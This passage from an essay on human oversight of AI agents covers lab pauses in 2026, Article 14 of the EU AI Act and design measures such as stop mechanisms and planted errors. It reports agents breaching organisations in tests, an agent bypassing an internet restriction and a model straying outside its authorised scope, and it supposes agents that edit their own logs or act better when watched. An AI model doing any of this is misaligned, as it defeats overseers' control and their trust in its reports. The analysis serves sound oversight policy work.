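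They also called their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Like Mindell's, it is therefore both, and a prescription only helps if somebody follows it. In a talk that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. That exception matters more now that Anthropic's models lead a quarter of the work on their successors. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual.

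*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much depends on incentives. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let the managers of her practice give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that economic incentives only partly explain why researchers concentrate on replacing people. The intellectual habits of computer science explain the rest, and researchers can change those without waiting for the market.

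### A pledge withdrawn and four halts

The companies that build the most capable agents tested both arguments in 2026. Anthropic had long promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the promise in a rewrite that took effect on February 24. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

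A company known for caution had made its caution depend on its rivals' position, which clearly supports Hendrycks's argument. There is a serious case for doing so, since a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead. But if three laboratories each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, none of them will pause in a close race, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

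Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece from November 2026, estimates that the first laboratory to achieve self-improvement might gain a lead of a month or two. It notes that the lead changes hands regularly and that Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones. On that estimate, Anthropic's condition for pausing would seldom be met. The piece also suggests that laboratory leaders do not trust one another with powerful AI, which would make each reluctant to stop first.

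Then, between August and September, Anthropic and OpenAI halted work four times:

| Announced or reported | Company | What it halted | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August 31 | Anthropic | External hacking evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests |
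| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training that got around an internet restriction |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI gave the dates of the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's September pause to an incident on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's shelved release, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal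 safety tests* (2026).

Competition does not make stopping impossible, since the two companies halted even though no law compelled them to and their rivals kept going. While OpenAI was holding back its next model, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. OpenAI does not seem to have suffered much. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that at the end of September it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

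The pauses were short, though, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for six months. Two weeks is a quarter to a half of the lead that Mint's writer thinks a winner could gain, which is a real setback but one a leader can absorb. The companies also chose what to halt and when to restart. OpenAI said it would resume its September work when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, and nobody outside the company could hold it to a particular standard.

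### What a pause after an incident shows about competition

An incident raises both quantities on the firm's side of the model. The firm's estimate of p rises because a hypothetical failure has now occurred, and F rises because customers, investors and regulators know about the problem. OpenAI had to explain the July incident in public. The agents had also broken into the company's own systems, and by September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Pausing was then in OpenAI's interest, whatever it thought about harm to others.

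The pauses therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, that companies will make sacrifices to control agents whose failures hurt the companies themselves. They do not show that companies take outsiders' losses into account. Showing that would require a company to stop before anything went wrong, while a rival was close and the damage would fall on somebody else. OpenAI had such a chance on June 27, when its staff investigated an alert about the agents and let the test continue. By stopping, it would have lost a few days of an internal evaluation.

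The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model. But it did so after three months of embarrassing disclosures, when another incident would have been unusually damaging. It is unclear whether the company would have made the same decision in May.

Anthropic's withdrawn pledge matters because it committed the company to stop before harm occurred if safeguards were missing. Competitive pressure is easier to resist after an incident, when the company's own losses are obvious, but by then the harm has happened. Pausing only after harm is tolerable for most accidents, since people repair the damage and learn from it. It gives no protection against a first failure that nobody can undo, which is what worries people about active loss of control.

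Anthropic's conduct in August also suggests that competition removes people from routine decisions but leaves them with authority over the whole programme. That month it made auto mode the default in Claude Code and reported the halt to its riskier training environments. Approval takes time on every action, whether or not anything is wrong. The power to stop a fleet of agents is almost no burden until somebody uses it, so rivals gain little by giving it up.

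This supports Mindell's thesis, because the authority to halt thousands of agents gives people more control than approving prompts they seldom refuse. But it also puts the whole burden of oversight on one decision. An engineer who refuses a command loses a minute, while an executive who halts training loses weeks, in front of investors, as competitors release new models, so the people who remain in the loop are under the most pressure not to act.

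### Slowing down together

Companies that hesitate to stop alone might agree to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, laboratories would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and the pace of progress, and finally governments would reach global agreements. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the plan includes strict limits on exports of AI chips.

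Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

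The value of such statements depends on what the companies would do if they could trust one another. A company willing to slow down if its rivals do needs only proof that they have, and outside evaluators can supply some of that proof. A company that would use its rivals' pause to get ahead needs the threat of a penalty. Either kind of company could easily agree in public. Altman matched only the commitment on evaluators, which lets outsiders see how fast a company is going but doesn't slow it down.

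Aaj Tak's *AI CEOs का पब्लिसिटी स्टंट*, a Hindi news report, describes two groups of skeptics. One thinks the chief executives are putting on a show to protect a monopoly, and the other thinks American companies want regulation because they are losing to China. A leading company could gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. But the report also cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that researchers haven't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed without great concern. Self-interest and concern about safety can coexist, and it is easier to judge the proposals by whether they would bind the companies that make them, as placing evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI would.

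On September 29, Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of these provisions sets a pace for AI development. In the model, an auditor helps if it makes failures easier to trace to the company, but the company still doesn't have to pay for them.

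Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, his newsletter of November 26, that OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity improved over successive rounds of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other laboratories to publish the same figures and proposed using them as a measure for pacing.

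A shared measure would help rivals verify that the others have slowed down, but perplexity is an incomplete one. Laboratories could compare their figures only if they tested their models on the same text in the same way. Perplexity also covers only pretraining, whereas the work OpenAI halted in August was reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches a model to pursue goals. And a laboratory could hold its models' perplexity constant while giving its agents more freedom and fewer reviewers.

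According to the same newsletter, OpenAI had by then released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Within two months of withholding Astra 6.1, the company was therefore selling a newer version. Its restraint was a delay, which is not evidence of bad faith, since the point of withholding a model is to fix it. Whether the delay was long enough depends on how reliably 6.2 stays within its authorised scope.

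Restraint in one country can also send users to another country's models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face was defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July, it used Chinese models because it couldn't use the best ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Trump administration had made limits on those models' hacking abilities a condition of release. More than 40 companies and other organisations, led by Nvidia, responded by forming an alliance for open AI security tools, which Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort.

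The episode supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since a safeguard drove a customer to a less restricted competitor within days. But it weakens their claim that governments will be unable to act, because an administration opposed to slowing AI down had imposed a binding condition on what two of the leading laboratories could sell. The rule caused problems because it stopped at the border and made no exception for a company under attack.

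Raghavan and Schneier point out that promoters also described earlier technologies, from the tractor to the industrial robot, as inevitable. Laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped all of them, "usually after significant preventable damage". In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. A company that has paused at its own expense while its competitors carried on has a commercial reason to want such rules, in addition to any other reasons.

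## Human oversight as a legal and design requirement

A company that keeps people in control of its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a law binds them both. The European Union has such a law for some uses of AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before companies sold general-purpose agents, but the law specifies what an overseer must be able to do. That makes it a useful test of the human-in-the-loop thesis as a prescription.

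### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. These are systems for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and assisting the police, and AI that is a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system or specify what the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must put in place.

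The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. She must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires her to approve each action. A machine at level 6 on Sheridan's scale, which acts unless a person vetoes it, could comply, and perhaps so could one at level 7 if she can still reverse its actions. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police and border work. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both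 will confirm one in 25. The true rate is probably higher, because both are looking at the same blurred face and are likely to make the same mistakes.

The law includes three of the six conditions for control. The overseer must see what matters, have the skill to judge it and be able to stop the machine. The law does not mention giving her enough time, though a regulator could infer this from the requirement that oversight match the system's risks and autonomy. Because the law makes an overseer compulsory, a company must have one even if it would not otherwise consider her worth keeping, but it can still hire the cheapest person who qualifies and give her too many cases.

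Article 14 omits the sixth condition. It mentions anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, which describe a malfunctioning machine. If an agent edits the record of its own actions, an overseer who meets every requirement in the article will still be monitoring a false record.

The provision on automation bias is also weak. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases the overseer handles in a day. An overseer with hundreds of cases may approve some without reading them, even if she knows about the bias.

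Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for the listed uses would otherwise have begun in August 2026.

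### Whether a general-purpose agent falls under it

An agent that writes code, books travel or summarises documents is usually outside Article 14, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. The same agent is covered if an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so the employer becomes responsible for designing oversight into an agent it did not build and may not be able to change.

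The rule therefore does not cover most of the agents whose overseers researchers have studied. It does not cover a coding agent that deletes a company's database. It probably would not have covered the July 2026 incidents even in the EU, because the Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and its code of practice commits developers of the riskiest ones to keep assessing and reducing risks after release. Those duties apply to the model as a whole and do not require anyone to be able to stop a particular agent.

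Classifying agents by use makes some sense, because a law requiring trained overseers for every agent would cover even one that sorts holiday photographs, and most companies would probably comply only on paper. But an agent's use can change from hour to hour, and a person who gives it a new task may not notice that different legal requirements now apply.

### Green's objection

Extending Article 14 to all agents would help only if overseers can do what it requires. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can do what such oversight rules ask of them. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that an official keeps the discretion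 to overrule the algorithm. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information.

A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to evade, since an agency can add an official who signs whatever the algorithm recommends. Giving officials discretion to override the algorithm can also fail. In studies Green cites, people struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, rejecting accurate recommendations and following inaccurate ones, so their overrides tended to make the results worse. He notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

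He argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, partly because judges remain free to depart from them. The developer of COMPAS, the score in the Wisconsin case, accepts that the score is sometimes wrong and advises staff to use their professional judgement. If judges cannot tell which scores are wrong, they will correct few of the mistakes, yet their discretion has helped to make the tool acceptable. Their discretion also moves the blame for a bad decision from the company that sold the score to the judge who relied on it.

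Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when they are made. Agents' work is sometimes easier to judge, because a reviewer can run the code or open the suspicious file. But the experiment on permission prompts suggests that his criticism still applies when people approve single actions. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he has since made a similar point about Google's spam protection, where human overseers review many cases on a tight schedule.

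Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, subject to a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the agency's planned form of oversight works. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in the loop. The agency must then publish the justification and pass public review before using the algorithm.

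Agent developers have mostly released their products before testing whether human oversight of them works. Anthropic sold a coding agent with permission prompts, and later measured how many dangerous commands people refuse. Under Green's rule, it would have had to run that experiment before selling the agent, and the result would have ruled out relying on the prompts alone.

His scheme would need changes for private companies. Public review suits a welfare agency, but a software company has no electorate, so a regulator, an insurer or a large customer would have to judge the evidence. Agents also change every few months, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. This is less of a problem for evidence about the overseers, because people tire of clicking "approve" whichever model produced the request.

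### Other reasons to have a person in the loop

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles a person may have in an automated system, many of which do not depend on that person catching errors. The first two columns of the table describe these roles, and the third applies each to an overseer who approves an agent's requests without reading them.

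| Role | Purpose | Can an approver who doesn't read fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, adjust for unusual situations or counter bias | No |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down in an emergency | Possibly, if somebody else raises the alarm |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | To let those affected deal with a human being | Only in appearance |
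| Accountability | To be someone who can bear the responsibility | Yes, but perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | To show that a human being took part | Yes |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Yes |
| "Warm body" | To preserve jobs | Yes |
| Interface | To help people use the system | Yes, if helping them is a separate task |

Requiring human approval can slow agents down even when the reviewer catches no errors. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. If a person had had to approve each one, clicking every ten seconds day and night without reading anything, the approvals would have taken eight days. She would have caught nothing, but the delay would have given staff more time to notice the agents.

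The finding that people approve most dangerous commands does not establish that large bank transfers need no human approval, because the bank may want a named person to be responsible or may want the delay. But holding even a careless approver accountable is fair only if she had enough time and information to see the problem and decide differently.

Some supporters of these laws openly aim to protect jobs. The Social Science Research Council (2026) describes human-in-the-loop provisions in American bills as a vital protection for workers who might lose their jobs, and cites a new Washington State law that requires a physician to review algorithmic decisions. Such a law can succeed as labour policy even if the physicians find few mistakes, so the jobs it protects are not evidence that the system is safe.

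Confusion about roles contributes to what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to supply something an algorithm lacks, such as common sense, but forget that the combination can have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms and take no joint position on which decisions to leave to people. They agree that regulators should state what the person in the loop is there to do and then regulate the whole system that person works in. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this well, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example".

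The final Article 14 states that its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and rights. This is mostly the corrective role, where the evidence on human performance is least favorable. The stop button serves the resilience role, where the record is better, since staff at the AI Security Institute ended every run within an hour of an alert.

### Leaving the most autonomous agents unbuilt

Designers have proposed several ways to make oversight work better, and the most restrictive is not to build some agents at all. Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents ranks systems by how much the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. People keep some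 control at every level except the highest, where the model writes and runs new code.

The paper bases its case on a review of research and product claims, sorted by the values at stake. The risk of inaccuracy grows with autonomy, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. For other values, such as helpfulness, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. The paper has no accident rates for the different levels of autonomy, so its conclusion that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance is a judgement.

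It is also unclear which agents the proposal would rule out. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and execute code, so only the constraints keep them from being fully autonomous. A user who lets her agent run any Python program removes most of those constraints without anyone building a new agent. A ban would therefore have to cover what people allow agents to do as well as what developers build.

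### Remedies for tired overseers

Companies already use semi-autonomous agents, and Mitchell and colleagues (2026) collect measures to keep the people overseeing these agents attentive and competent. Developers would have to build some of these measures into the software, and employers would have to organise others.

Batch review interrupts the reviewer less and lets them judge related actions together, but it can miss a bad method, as it would have with the fly data.

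An overseer can also record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. A programmer, for example, might list the files a task should affect and then compare that list with what the agent changed. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to agree with the first answer one sees. The paper notes early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI, so agent developers who want satisfied customers have a reason to leave such features out.

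Of the remedies, planting errors best fits Green's demand for evidence. The employer puts known mistakes into the agent's output and counts how many the overseer finds. If a reviewer catches 29 planted errors in a row, the employer can be 95% confident that she catches at least 90% of errors of that kind, because a reviewer who caught fewer would have less than a 5% chance of such a run (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Without planted errors, if only one action in 10,000 is a real failure, the employer would need about 290,000 actions to get 29 failures, and might never learn of those she missed. Airports test their staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

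Planted errors also have limits, because they resemble mistakes people have already thought of, while an agent may make one that nobody expected. Reviewers who know about the tests may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people tend to work towards whatever is measured.

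Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, so that they rest and keep their skills. If a reviewer spends one day in five doing the task without AI, the company pays her for five days but gets four days of reviews, so each review costs a quarter more. In a competitive market, this gives the company one more reason to drop the reviewer, so it is more likely to keep rotating staff if its rivals have to do the same.

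Separating roles means that whoever approves the work should not benefit from its approval. The developer who directs an agent usually wants its code merged, particularly if her employer counts merged pull requests, but she also knows best what she asked for. An independent reviewer is less tempted to approve the work without checking it properly, but knows less about its purpose. A company could ask the developer whether the agent did what she wanted, and ask somebody else whether the code is safe.

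The paper points out that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits do not rely on the overseer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they still work when the overseer is tired. That is a strong argument for starting with them. However, the evidence for the measures is uneven. Much of it comes from research on other kinds of automation, and the authors devised a few of the measures themselves. They ask other researchers to test the measures on agents. No published trial appears to have compared a team that uses the whole set with one that doesn't.

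### Approval at chosen points

The companion report on agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's own framework for agents gives four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set.

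Companies have built human oversight into agents in several ways. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks. Amazon's agent service can ask for a simple yes or hand control back so that the user can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a step. Editing lets a reviewer fix a small mistake instead of accepting it or stopping the work.

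The companion report also recommends that developers build the stop mechanism outside the agent, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. This partly fills a gap in Article 14, which lacks safeguards against a machine that works against its overseer. IBM's version escalates from slowing the agent's use of tools to cutting it off from sensitive resources and finally shutting it down. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", bundles of actions that a person can reverse together.

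These descriptions of good practice include no figures for how many errors each design catches. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a central weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by flooding reviewers with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries. They also acknowledge that their controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or faulty. The report does not cover agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal.

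The proposal for graduated autonomy is to require fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one action in 10,000, a company needs to check about 30,000 actions and find no failures. A thousand agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, can produce that many in an hour and a half, but a person who spends 30 seconds on each action needs 250 hours to check them.

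An agent's track record also depends on how many of its failures reviewers notice. If an agent fails in 1% of its actions and reviewers notice 13.6% of the failures, it will seem to fail about once in 700 actions. An agent that behaves better when somebody is checking could be given more autonomy than it should have. A new version of the model should have to start a new record.

### Machines check the actions and people set the limits

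Alternatively, programs rather than people could check each action, while people decide what agents may do and judge their plans. Anthropic's auto mode is an example, and Microsoft has recommended sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a human reviewer.

The case for taking people out of the loop is strongest where they make the result worse. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of experiments, in which AI alone was substantially better at detecting fake hotel reviews than AI with a person in the loop. The column suggests that if AI could land an aircraft using far more variables than a pilot can combine, the safest course might be to switch off the pilot's control. Mindell would reply that pilots are needed when something happens that the designers did not foresee.

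The same reply applies to limits. Whoever writes them has to imagine what an agent might do, and the staff at the AI Security Institute had not thought to put outsiders off limits. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps of this kind. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything nobody thought of is forbidden until a person decides whether to allow it. People would then be deciding the cases nobody anticipated, which is where Mindell thinks they are most valuable.

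Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how much the list of normal actions covers. If 50 agents together perform 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer spends seven minutes on each exception, she can handle about eight an hour. If the list covers 99% of actions, she gets ten exceptions an hour, slightly more than she can handle. At 95% coverage she gets 50, and soon approves them without reading them. The method therefore works best for agents with a narrow job, because a company can list their normal actions. It is hardest to use with a general-purpose agent, which people buy for tasks they have not thought of yet.

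Judging plans has a similar weakness. A person who approves a plan controls what happens only if the agent follows it, and a written plan does not force the agent to do so. Software outside the agent would have to compare each action with the plan and stop the agent when an action departs from it. That is feasible for a plan such as "change these four files" but much harder for "improve the checkout page".

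This arrangement can satisfy the strong version of the human-in-the-loop thesis for the work as a whole. The person can see the plan, the limits and the exceptions, and can change them before most harm occurs. She has no such control over a single action that the limits wrongly permit, so irreversible actions should still require her approval. The arrangement is also closer to Mindell's ideal than permission prompts are. Armstrong chose how much the lander's computer would do and changed that choice when he saw the ground, rather than approving each firing of the thrusters.

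Unlike Armstrong, many users of agents cannot change the mode themselves. In auto mode, Anthropic controls the default rules and the model that applies them, and users cannot see everything the model allows in time to object. When only the developer can change the limits, people still control the agent, but they work for the developer, do not know the user's business, and will not bear the loss if the user's data disappear. For high-risk uses, by contrast, Article 14 requires that whoever oversees the system for the deployer be able to intervene in its operation and stop it.
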